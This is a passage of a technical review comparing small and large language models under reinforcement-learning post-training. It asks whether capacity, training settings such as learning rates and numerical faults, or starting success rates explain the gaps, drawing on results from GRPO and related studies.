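The smallest and largest models differ by only 1.8 points on single commonsense checks but by 15.8 points on passing all eight. Much of the larger gap would come from the small difference on each check compounding. If the checks were independent, a model that passes each one 95.1% of the time would pass all eight 67% of the time, and a model that passes each one 96.9% of the time would pass all eight 78% of the time.

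Magnification doesn't explain the whole gap in success. The models are 27 points apart on single hard constraints, before any multiplication. Nearly every plan from the 1.5-billion model that met all the user's constraints was also a success (33.4% of its plans met them and 33.1% succeeded), so those constraints are what held it back. This row of the table is the best evidence for the capacity view, because a small model might plausibly run out of capacity when it has to keep a running total within a budget while choosing hotels and transport.

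### A different algorithm for the smallest model

Wu and colleagues also compared GRPO with two variants meant to improve exploration. DAPO discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. ARPO starts extra branches of a rollout where the model becomes more uncertain about its next token. Wu and colleagues used the category reward for the two smaller models and the dense reward for the largest.

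| Algorithm | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 |
| DAPO | 36.9 | 45.6 | 58.4 |
| ARPO | 37.5 | 47.5 | 58.3 |

ARPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 7.4 points. Under GRPO with the same reward, the 3-billion model had been 18.1 points ahead, so ARPO closed about 41% of the gap without adding parameters, though it used 19% more GPU time. Neither variant helped the larger models, and both lowered the 7-billion model's score by more than four points.

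For those who blame training choices, this comes close to a direct demonstration of their view. GRPO, the standard algorithm, suited the larger models but held the smallest one back, so a comparison that used only GRPO would have overstated the effect of size. The DAPO result is especially suggestive because GRPO already learns nothing from groups with identical rewards, and Wu and colleagues did not replace the groups they discarded. Discarding them could therefore only change how much weight the remaining groups received, which is a detail of optimisation.

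Supporters of a capacity limit can reply that most of the gap remained, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model was still 10.7 points behind the 3-billion one. The best of the six runs at each size on the standard training set scored 37.5%, 49.9% and 62.8%, so each step up in size still added more than 12 points. But six runs per size is a small search. Wu and colleagues did not combine ARPO with the staged reward, which was the best reward for the 1.5-billion model under GRPO, or try other learning rates or longer training.

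The 41% figure is uncertain because it compares single runs. The five runs of Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model have a 95% interval of ±4.3 points, which implies a standard deviation between runs of roughly 3.5 to 5 points. If Wu and colleagues' runs vary as much, two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by 5 to 7 points. The baseline of 30.1% was also the lowest of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's four GRPO scores, and ARPO beat the highest by only 2.6 points. The gaps between model sizes are larger and recur under every reward, so they are much less likely to be due to chance.

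The choice of training requests had a bigger effect than the algorithm. Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion model with the staged reward on four sets of 1,000 requests. It scored 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% after the same number of updates on hard requests alone. That is lower than any score the 1.5-billion model got after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score to a shortage of successful rollouts, but it would have looked like a severe capacity limit if this had been the only 3-billion run.

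### Small models and harder mathematics

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, argue that the limit depends on task difficulty. They define a "capacity boundary" as a threshold below which better algorithms cannot make up for a model's limited expressive power. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters using LoRA, first with SFT and then with GRPO, with four rollouts per group. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, average reward rose at every model size. On MATH, a set of competition problems ranging from Level 1 to Level 5, the 3-billion-parameter model's reward climbed steadily, while the 0.5-billion-parameter model's stayed flat or fluctuated.

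Hard training problems even seemed to harm the two smaller models somewhat. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 18.7% after training on all five levels and 21.5% after training on Levels 1 to 3 only. The 1.5-billion model scored 36.6% and 38.4%, and the 3-billion model scored about 47% either way. The easier set was also smaller, so Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion model on a random sample of all levels with the same number of problems. The model did worse than with the full set, which suggests that the benefit came from leaving out hard problems. They conclude that such problems lie beyond a small model's representational capacity and only add noise to its training.

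The contrast between GSM8K and MATH is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two sets of runs differed in training settings as well as difficulty. Yadav and colleagues say that the rising curves on GSM8K validate their settings, but they used different ones for MATH, and any of the changes could flatten a reward curve. For MATH, the learning rate was less than a third as high, the penalty for drifting from the reference model was four times as strong, and training made one pass through the data instead of two. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's batch was also less than half as large.

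The comparison between sizes on MATH has a similar problem. To fit the models into memory, the researchers used batches of 20 rollouts for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model therefore made two-thirds more updates in one pass through the same problems.

To check whether LoRA was responsible, Yadav and colleagues trained all the weights of the 0.5-billion-parameter model and again found no benefit from the harder problems. They infer that the limit comes from the model's size. However, they kept the same learning rate and drift penalty, so the result is evidence against LoRA as the cause but does not rule out the other training choices.

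Their own results also show that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had not reached its limit after training on MATH. On the MATH test problems with numerical answers, it scored 39.0% after training on all levels of MATH and 44.6% after training on GSM8K. GSM8K's easier problems or the different settings could explain the higher score. The 0.5-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, scoring 20.2% after MATH and 16.3% after GSM8K, so the case for a capacity limit is stronger at that size.

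Yadav and colleagues suggest that a small model rarely samples a correct solution to a hard problem and so gets little guidance about how to improve. This is the starting-policy explanation, which doesn't require a capacity limit.

Some failures involved formatting. On Level 5 problems, the evaluation program could not extract an answer from 20.2% of the 0.5-billion-parameter model's outputs, compared with 13.3% for the 3-billion model. In one case, a 1.5-billion model correctly derived x = −1 but wrote 1 on the answer line. The MATH reward subtracted 6 points for an answer that the program could not extract and at most 2.3 for a wrong one. For a model that seldom solves a problem, much of the difference in reward within a group would therefore come from formatting.

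Yadav and colleagues also point to outputs that repeat the same step until they run out of tokens, and consider this consistent with a capacity boundary. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It tested small transformers on graph puzzles. On one puzzle, a 12-layer model succeeded almost perfectly, while a 2-layer model looped about ten times on average. On another, even the 12-layer model could not reliably learn the correct first move, which the paper attributes to a pattern that is hard to learn in training. Having too few layers and facing a hard-to-learn pattern led to similar behaviour, so repetition alone does not show that a model lacks capacity.

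### Whether hard problems need a minimum size

Theoretical work offers a more direct argument for a minimum size. These models are transformers, which produce each token with one pass through a stack of layers. The number of layers, or depth, therefore limits how many sequential operations a model can perform per token.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved such a limit for function composition, in which the result of one lookup determines the next. For a chain of L lookups, a model with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt's length. With one more layer, the number of parameters needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of that length, which is exponentially slower. Unlike earlier results for models with several layers, their proof relies on no unproven conjecture.

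The theorem describes how requirements grow but sets no useful minimum for a real model. It rules out models whose number of attention heads, head dimension and numerical precision multiply to at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the prompt length and L is the number of layers. For a million-token prompt, the formula taken at face value gives a threshold of 2.4 with one layer and 1.06 with two, and any practical model is far above both.

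Chen and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model can solve the same task with very few parameters if it writes down the intermediate results. The models that Wu and colleagues and Yadav and colleagues trained all write out their reasoning, so a limit on what they can do in a single pass doesn't directly limit what they can do over thousands of tokens.

Even for a single pass, the required depth varies greatly with the task and the assumptions. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) studies an idealized transformer that can combine several links of a chain in parallel. With L layers, it can always handle up to 2^(L−1) − 1 reasoning steps, which is more than 134 million for 28 layers. By contrast, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives an example of a chain that, under a standard conjecture, no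 fixed number of layers is enough to follow at every length. The paper adds that it is still difficult to prove such limits for ordinary multi-layer transformers on its own task without restricting how they use attention.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tests this kind of strictly sequential problem on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models must track an object through a series of rotations and name its final orientation out of 60 possibilities. Without written reasoning, every model scored at most 3% at every length, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. With written reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 62% for four rotations and 29% for eight, but no model scored more than 7.5% beyond eight. Theory predicts the failure without written steps, but this failure affected large and small models alike, so it cannot explain why large models do better.

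Errors can accumulate in written reasoning. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, argues that small inaccuracies grow exponentially with the number of steps unless each step is extremely precise. This could favour larger models if they make fewer errors per step. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes the chain 60% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time completes it only 35% of the time. This is a weaker version of the capacity argument, in which small models are less reliable at each step. But it doesn't show that the number of parameters determines the error rate, and better training could reduce that rate.

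Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, provide the best experimental evidence that models still need depth when they write out their reasoning. They trained small models from scratch on synthetic grade-school problems with step-by-step solutions, so they controlled both the data and the architecture. A 20-layer model with a width of 576 averaged 94.0% across their tests, while a 4-layer model with a width of 1,920 and about twice as many parameters averaged 68.6%.

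Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal activations and found a likely reason why depth matters. Before writing the first step, a model works out which quantities it will need, and deeper layers identify quantities that are further removed from the question. Writing out the solution doesn't help with this planning, because the planning comes first. They add that if the training data included the planning as written text, the model would no longer need the extra depth. Reinforcement learning might encourage a model to write such plans, so even this limit could depend on training.

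Differences in depth don't explain the results either. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 28 layers for both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, and 36 for the 3-billion model. If depth were the constraint, the 3-billion model should have been the best travel planner, and the other two should have been about equal. Tan and colleagues also found the largest gain in mathematics between 3 and 7 billion parameters, even though the larger model has fewer layers.

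Trained models may not make full use of their depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that they use about half their layers to refine next-token probabilities and do not use more layers for problems with more steps. The paper suggests that width might be an important bottleneck instead. That would fit the travel-planning results better, because the 7-billion-parameter model is wider than the two smaller ones. But none of these theoretical results gives a minimum width for planning a trip or solving a competition problem, so distillation remains the more direct test of capacity.

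## The view that small models are badly trained

A software fault, a rounding error or a poorly chosen learning rate can make a training run fail, and the resulting reward curve can look like that of a model too small to learn. People who attribute the gap between model sizes to poor optimisation argue that many failures blamed on capacity have such causes. ARPO's gain at 1.5 billion parameters supports this view, but the best evidence for it comes from runs in which researchers found a fault, fixed it and trained the same model again.

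### Hidden faults in models below 500 million parameters

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) investigated why reinforcement learning so often fails in very small models. They trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on each of three datasets (simple children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text), which gave 15 combinations. They first applied SFT with LoRA, then trained a reward model to prefer original text to versions they had damaged by cutting sentences short, shuffling them or attaching a continuation from another text. Finally, they applied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and uses a second network instead of a group average.

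A fault in some versions of the training software froze LoRA's added weights, the only ones it trains, when the model moved from SFT to PPO. The model still produced rollouts, the reward model scored them and the program computed a loss, but no weights changed. The software gave no warning, so the flat reward curve could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model had reached its limit. Haque and colleagues fixed this by merging the SFT weights into the main model and adding new trainable LoRA weights.

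Another fault came from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. PPO uses the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting model, computed as exp(log p_current − log p_start). Early in training the two are almost identical, so the ratio should be close to 1. But bfloat16 can store numbers between 4 and 8 only in steps of 1/32, so subtracting two nearly equal log-probabilities leaves mostly rounding error. Haque and colleagues report ratios above one million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters, which crashed the runs. Switching all PPO calculations to a 32-bit format stopped the crashes.

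Rounding in that subtraction is unlikely to be the whole cause. For log-probabilities between −4 and −8, this rounding changes the ratio by about 3%, but a ratio of one million requires the difference to be off by 13.8. Larger errors presumably built up earlier in the calculation.

The remaining fault began when the reward model gave some outputs extreme scores. Such an output gets a far larger advantage than the others, so the update pushes the policy hard towards it, even if the starting model was very unlikely to produce it. The policy then drifts into text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, and ends up producing nonsense. To prevent this, Haque and colleagues rescaled the rewards and clipped them at three standard deviations. They also skipped minibatches in which the average probability ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous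 weights whenever an update produced infinite or undefined values.

They tested the repairs on the 70-million-parameter model with children's stories. Without any repair, the reward did not change. When they unfroze the LoRA weights by hand but left out the reference model, the run crashed on its first small batch. With all the repairs, the run completed its 250 updates. This is good evidence that the original failure was technical, but it does not show that the faults are peculiar to small models, because a program that freezes LoRA weights could do so with a model of any size.

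After the repairs, all 15 runs finished without collapsing, but most did not improve. The reward rose significantly in only three, all with the two largest models, and fell significantly in one. The 70-million-parameter model got slightly worse on all three kinds of text. These significance tests account for variation between 200 test prompts but not between repeated training runs.

Haque and colleagues argue that whether a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on its fluency rather than its size. All three significant gains occurred where the model's perplexity after SFT was below 20 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The best support comes from the 410-million-parameter model, which improved on children's stories, where its perplexity was 6.5, and got worse on Wikipedia text, where it was 25.4. But the 70-million-parameter model's perplexity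 was never below 51, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and fluency for the smallest model. All five models also shared one learning rate, so even the repaired runs may not show each model's best performance.

### A web agent that learns, deteriorates or collapses

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied how much the learning rate matters when the software works. They trained Qwen3-VL, a model that reads text and images, to operate small web pages by clicking, typing and choosing from menus. The main experiment used the 4-billion-parameter version, which read each page as text and had already gone through SFT. In 18 GRPO runs, they varied the learning rate, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the random seed, the starting weights and the clipping limit.

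The paper describes its 11 test tasks as largely mastered, although the agent succeeded in only 27 of 55 attempts (49.1%) after SFT. It solved some tasks almost every time and others much less often. The tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. The runs in the table started from the SFT model and had no drift penalty.

| Learning rate | Success (%) | Change from SFT, with 95% interval (points) |
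|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.7 | +3.6 (0.0 to 10.9) |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 33.3 | −15.0 (−20.9 to −9.5) |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | −49.1 (−62.7 to −36.4) |

None of the 18 runs produced a credible gain. The 3.6-point gain in the first row looks like chance, because the same recipe averaged 49.7% over six training seeds. At the two higher rates, the agent mostly failed by writing invalid commands, which made up 63% of outcomes at the middle rate and 98% at the highest.

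Adding a drift penalty was enough to prevent the collapse. With the penalty, a run at the highest learning rate gave the same outcome as the SFT model in all 55 attempts. Someone who had tried only that rate without a penalty might have concluded that a 4-billion-parameter model was too small for this kind of training.

To check that their training setup could work at all, Gan and colleagues applied it unchanged to ten other tasks. On these, the SFT model succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it used greedy decoding. In a line-drawing task, for example, greedy decoding never succeeded but sampling did 58% of the time. In the best run, training raised greedy success on the ten tasks from 20% to 42%, a gain of 22 points (95% interval 8 to 40). Five of the six runs improved, and the average gain over all six was 13 points. Runs at the lowest learning rate, which had not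 improved the mastered tasks, gained 12 points with one seed and 18 with another.

Gan and colleagues explain the contrast by pointing out that GRPO makes successful samples more likely, so it can improve greedy behaviour only if sampling finds something better. On the mastered tasks, sampling succeeded 32–38% of the time, well below the greedy success rate of 49%. Some of the 22-point gain may be regression to the mean, because the researchers picked tasks with low greedy scores relative to sampling. Even so, the result makes a broken pipeline an unlikely explanation for the earlier failures.

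It also limits how much bad training can explain. A poor learning rate explains the damage and the collapse, but none of the settings Gan and colleagues tried produced a credible gain on the mastered tasks.

### Why a shared learning rate is not neutral

Tan and colleagues used the same training settings at every size "to ensure a fair comparison". This practice is common. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), for example, lists the same GRPO learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for models with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters. However, the same settings can change some models much more than others.

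Most of these runs use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) reports updates of about 0.2 times the learning rate per weight in both the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. At the same learning rate, each weight therefore changes by about the same amount in both models, but the combined effect of these changes can differ.

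A unit inside a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If every input is 1 and every weight increases by 10⁻⁶, the sum rises by 0.001 with 1,000 inputs and by 0.008 with 8,000. Real updates don't all push the sum in the same direction, and networks rescale their internal values, so width alone does not predict the effect. Still, there is no reason to expect equal weight changes to shift the output probabilities equally in networks of different widths.

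Small models can also get a worse training signal. When a small model rarely succeeds, few of its groups contain both successes and failures, so the signal is weak. AdamW scales up this weak signal, and the model may then take steps of nearly the usual size in a direction that depends more on chance.

Gan and colleagues found that the same learning rate can affect models of different sizes unevenly. On text pages, training at 10⁻⁵ changed the 4-billion-parameter model's most probable next token in 50–93% of the situations they checked, compared with 5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. When the input was screenshots of the pages instead, training harmed the larger model more. The table gives the success rates (%) with screenshots.

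| Learning rate | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 70.9 | 45.5 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 52.7 | 38.2 |

The larger model is 5.4 points ahead at the lowest learning rate and 25.4 points behind at the middle one. With 55 attempts per figure, the lead could easily be chance, but the deficit is much less likely to be. A study that used 10⁻⁵ for both sizes would have found that the smaller model trained better. Using the same learning rate for both sizes can therefore hide or exaggerate the benefit of a larger model.

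The same problem arises in comparisons of batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes GRPO runs on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Raising the batch from 128 to 256 prompts at a fixed learning rate slowed progress per sample. When the researchers also multiplied the learning rate by √2, the learning curves for the two batch sizes nearly coincided. Without that second run, they might have blamed the slowdown on the larger batch instead of the badly matched learning rate.

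Keeping the learning rate fixed across model sizes can be reasonable. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In the SFT stage before DPO, no moderate learning rate was best for every size of Qwen3, but the researchers used one rate for all sizes because separate rates would have introduced another difference between the models they wanted to compare. This is a reasonable way to study what one recipe does at different sizes, but a claim about what a small model can do should be based on training at a rate that suits that model.

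### How the best learning rate varies

The margin for error in the learning rate can be narrow. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) compares two learning rates for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. At the better rate, the reward climbed steadily and the answers shrank from about 1,000 tokens to 200. At four times that rate, the reward collapsed and the answers stayed long. If the best rates for two model sizes differed by a factor of four, training both at the same rate could work well for one model and fail for the other.

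Zhao and colleagues measured the best learning rate for GRPO directly. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems at learning rates spaced by a factor of √2 and picked the rate with the highest final accuracy on 4,500 separate problems. With AdamW, the best rate was 1.41 × 10⁻⁶ at both 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it was 5.66 × 10⁻⁶ for the smaller model and one step lower, 4 × 10⁻⁶, for the larger.

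Model size affected the best learning rate more in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The best rate fell from 4 × 10⁻⁵ at 1.7 billion parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁵ at 4 and 8 billion, and to 10⁻⁵ at 14 billion. The two GRPO results don't follow this trend, so it would be risky to extrapolate from SFT when setting learning rates for reinforcement learning.

A model's training history can matter more than a modest difference in size. Zhao and colleagues also trained two 1.2-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, using AdamW for pretraining and SFT in one and Muon in the other. They then trained both with GRPO using AdamW, and the best learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the model first trained with AdamW and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the one first trained with Muon. Choosing one good learning rate for each model size may therefore not be enough.

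These results make it less likely that Tan and colleagues' learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was badly wrong for their smaller models, since it is close to the best rate at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. However, the two studies used different models and batch sizes, and Zhao and colleagues did not test GRPO at 0.5 or 72 billion parameters.

LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. For supervised fine-tuning, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the best LoRA rate is 10⁻³ for every model size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a factor of 20 to 100, depending on model size, and warns that people often keep the full fine-tuning rate by mistake. If the best LoRA rate is also the same across model sizes in reinforcement learning, using one rate for all sizes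 is less of a problem in LoRA comparisons than in full fine-tuning comparisons.

To check on LoRA, Yadav and colleagues trained all the weights of their smallest model at the LoRA learning rate. Because of the difference between the two methods, one rate is unlikely to have suited both, so the check is weak evidence about LoRA as well as about size. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* offers better evidence that LoRA was not to blame. It reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even with very few added weights. Its explanation is that reinforcement learning "requires very low capacity", meaning the capacity of the trainable update. A model may still need many parameters to solve the task.

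### Tuning across sizes and budgets

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in a Google DeepMind study, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents to play Starpilot, a space shooter, and Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. The agents learned from scratch, so pretraining could not give the larger ones a head start.

For each of several compute budgets, Zheng and colleagues tried seven learning rates and seven batch sizes on four model sizes. That makes 196 combinations per budget, each repeated with different seeds. They resampled the seeds to find out which settings could plausibly be best, then fitted power laws that predict good settings from the budget C:

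best batch size = a × C^b

best learning rate = c × C^d

The batch-size exponent b was 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax, so with ten times the compute, the best batch size is about 2.5 times as large in Starpilot and 1.8 times as large in Craftax. The best learning rate fell by only 5% in Starpilot and 17% in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. To test the laws, the researchers fitted them to smaller compute budgets and predicted settings for a budget ten times larger. The predicted settings scored 32.0 in Starpilot and 63.5 in Craftax, close to the full search's best scores of 32.3 and 64.8.

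They then used the laws to set up a comparison of model sizes, with ten seeds for each combination of size and budget. Over the whole range, the best model size grew about 2.7-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. This second stage is an imperfect model for language-model research because the laws predict settings from the budget alone, so all sizes with the same budget still shared one learning rate.

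In Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute. Zheng and colleagues compared the best results of two model sizes, and the larger one did better at 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. They suspect the game's rules are the cause. On most levels an agent must defeat eight enemies to open the door to the next level, but the first level's door is always open. Agents first learn to fight because it is easier. Later they stop fighting and go straight through the door, which brings more reward.

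Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the agents did not need more capacity at that point because they were replacing one skill with another. The smaller model would then have had an advantage because it could play through more of the game with the same compute. The success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon changed as this explanation predicts. If the team had tested only the middle budget, they would have concluded that the smaller model was better.

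These agents are tiny networks with no language training, so their exponents do not carry over to GRPO. Researchers can still use part of the method by searching for good settings at small budgets and checking the predictions at a larger one. Searching 196 combinations of settings with a 72-billion-parameter language model would be very expensive, which helps explain why so many studies use one learning rate for all model sizes.

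### Whether better training would close the gap

Supporters of a capacity limit can accept all these repairs and still expect large models to win. Let a run's shortfall be the distance between its score and the best score that the same model could reach with the same compute. Then:

measured gap = (large model's best − small model's best) + (small model's shortfall − large model's shortfall)

Suppose a large model scores 60% and could reach 65% with better training, while a small one scores 30% and could reach 45%. The measured gap is 30 points, of which 20 would remain if both were well trained. Improving only the small model's training would shrink the gap to 15 points, which understates the real difference. A large improvement shows that the small model was scoring far below what it could reach, but it doesn't show how big the gap would be if both models were well trained.

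Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) describe such a repair in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*. GRPO lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on one programming test from 8.8% to 6.3%. The score rose to 11.8% when they trained fewer LoRA weights, in fewer parts of the model, and doubled the reward for correct code. On harder competition problems, the same changes raised the score from 2.3% to 3.0%, still below the model's 3.3% before GRPO. The researchers compared several repairs on the same tests they report, so the best result may be somewhat inflated.

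Ghosh and colleagues also compared groups of 4 and 16 rollouts on school mathematics. The larger groups helped their 1.5-billion-parameter model but gave diminishing returns at 4 and 7 billion. This suggests that a shared group size, like a shared learning rate, can favour some models over others. However, the three models come from different families, and the smallest had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the difference may not be due to size.

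Zhao and colleagues' experiment with two Qwen3 models is a more direct test, because each model had its own learning-rate search and three training runs at the selected rate. With AdamW, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% on a set of 500 competition problems and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 85.2%. On a harder set, they scored 40.6% and 48.9%. The standard deviations between runs were at most 1.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

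A poorly matched learning rate cannot explain much of these gaps either. But Zhao and colleagues did not tune the group size or the length of training separately for each model, and both models had to finish within 3,072 tokens. They also used the same numerical precision and loss function for both, and these choices can affect a model's fitted ceiling. The gap that remained after tuning could therefore shrink under a better recipe, or it could reflect capacity or what each model had learned before reinforcement learning.

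## The view that the starting policy decides

The gap that remained between Zhao and colleagues' two well-tuned models may have existed before reinforcement learning began. The third view holds that most gaps between model sizes do. Pretraining gives larger models a higher starting success rate and more varied correct attempts, and reinforcement learning builds on these advantages. On this view, parameters matter mainly because they help a model learn more from pretraining, so a small model that began with the same success rate as a large one should learn about as well.

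### How often a group teaches anything

Under a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO learns only from mixed groups. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p in each of G independent rollouts. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Wu and colleagues trained their travel-planning agents with groups of eight rollouts and 32 requests per update. The table shows the formula's results for the agents' success rates after SFT, under the simplifying assumption that every request is equally hard.

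| Parameters (billions) | Success rate (%) | Mixed groups (%) | Mixed groups per update | Mixed groups with only one success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 44 | 14 | 77 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 65 | 21 | 61 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 83 | 26 | 41 |

The 7-billion-parameter model would get almost twice as many useful groups per update as the 1.5-billion one, so it should learn faster from the same requests. Its updates should also be less noisy. The sampling error of an average over 14 groups would be about 36% larger than that of an average over 26, even if every mixed group were equally informative. The smaller model's mixed groups are also less informative, because about three-quarters of them contain a single success. GRPO reinforces everything in that one rollout, including choices that had nothing to do with the success.

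Real requests differ in difficulty, which lowers all these shares. The formula's second derivative, −G(G − 1)[p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)], is negative for any p between 0 and 1 when G is at least 2, so the curve is concave. Averaging it over requests of unequal difficulty therefore gives less than its value at the average success rate. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved half the requests 13.8% of the time and never solved the rest, its average would still be 6.9%, but only 35% of its groups would be mixed. If it always solved 6.9% of requests and never solved the others, no group would be mixed.

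When requests differ in difficulty, a model with a higher average success rate can even have fewer mixed groups. A model that solves a quarter of the requests 48.8% of the time and never solves the rest also averages 12.2%, but only 25% of its groups are mixed, compared with 44% for a model that solves each request 6.9% of the time. The average starting success rate is therefore not enough to predict how much a model will learn.

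The travel-planning results also count against a simple version of this explanation. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did no better with the dense reward, which doesn't depend on mixed groups, than with the success-only reward. A shortage of mixed groups therefore doesn't seem to have held it back. The starting policy could still have mattered in other ways, since the gap in odds between the models already existed after SFT.

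### Whether more rollouts make up for a low success rate

At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight rollouts has only a 7.7% chance of containing a success. Raising that chance to 50% takes about 69 rollouts, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. For a small success rate p, the number is roughly 0.69/p, so a task that the model solves once in a thousand attempts needs about 690. Sampling this many rollouts is more practical with a small model, because each token takes less compute to generate. If answers are equally long, 69 rollouts from a 0.5-billion-parameter model take about as much compute as five from a 7-billion-parameter model.

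Increasing the group size produces more mixed groups only if the total number of rollouts also increases. Suppose a model with a 1% success rate generates 6,900 rollouts. Dividing them into 100 groups of 69 gives about 50 mixed groups, while dividing them into groups of eight gives about 67, spread over many more problems. With a fixed total, larger groups make a signal on any particular problem more likely but reduce the number of groups that provide one.

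Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this arithmetic in a setting where they controlled everything a model had learned beforehand. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest but fails one time in five. In a few games, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers varied how often the training games showed a switch from the key to another tool, and this set how often a model would try the switch before reinforcement learning.

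Of 210 GRPO runs, 53 learned the switch for all nine test rules, 138 for none and only 19 for some. The best predictor of a run's success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, which the researchers calculated from the base model before training. About 10 such groups gave a run a 10% chance of learning more than half the rules, about 35 gave a 50% chance, and 80 gave a 90% chance. When the total was fixed at 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned more than half the rules with groups of 4 or 16, three of ten with groups of 64, and one of ten with groups of 256.

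Near the threshold, two runs of the same recipe can reach very different final performance. A small model may therefore look unstable simply because it starts with few successes. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found similar variation in a 1-billion-parameter language model. When they started reinforcement learning from early checkpoints, after 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some seeds improved and others did not.

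Larger groups have an advantage that this count leaves out, which is that several successes on one problem give a more reliable update. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured the trade-off. They divided the total number of rollouts C into three factors:

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

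The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two sets of mathematics problems. The model initially solved the easy problems 30–60% of the time and the hard ones at most 6.25% of the time. Group sizes ranged from 8 to 2,048. On both sets, the best group size rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. It reached 512 on the easy set, where groups of 2,048 did no better, and levelled off sooner on the hard set.

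On easy problems, larger groups mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do, increasing the share it solved in all four test attempts. On hard problems, they mainly increased the share solved at least once in four attempts, because more sampling turned up rare successes. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also found that training on one problem can undo progress on another, and that larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

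More rollouts helped less on hard problems, which are the ones a weak model would need help with. Varying the group size changed the validation reward by 9.2% on the easy set but only 3.1% on the hard one. On problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups increased the share solved at least once but lowered the average reward. In other experiments, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues found that larger groups did not change the final outcome. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which used an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, reports that larger groups generally lowered final scores.

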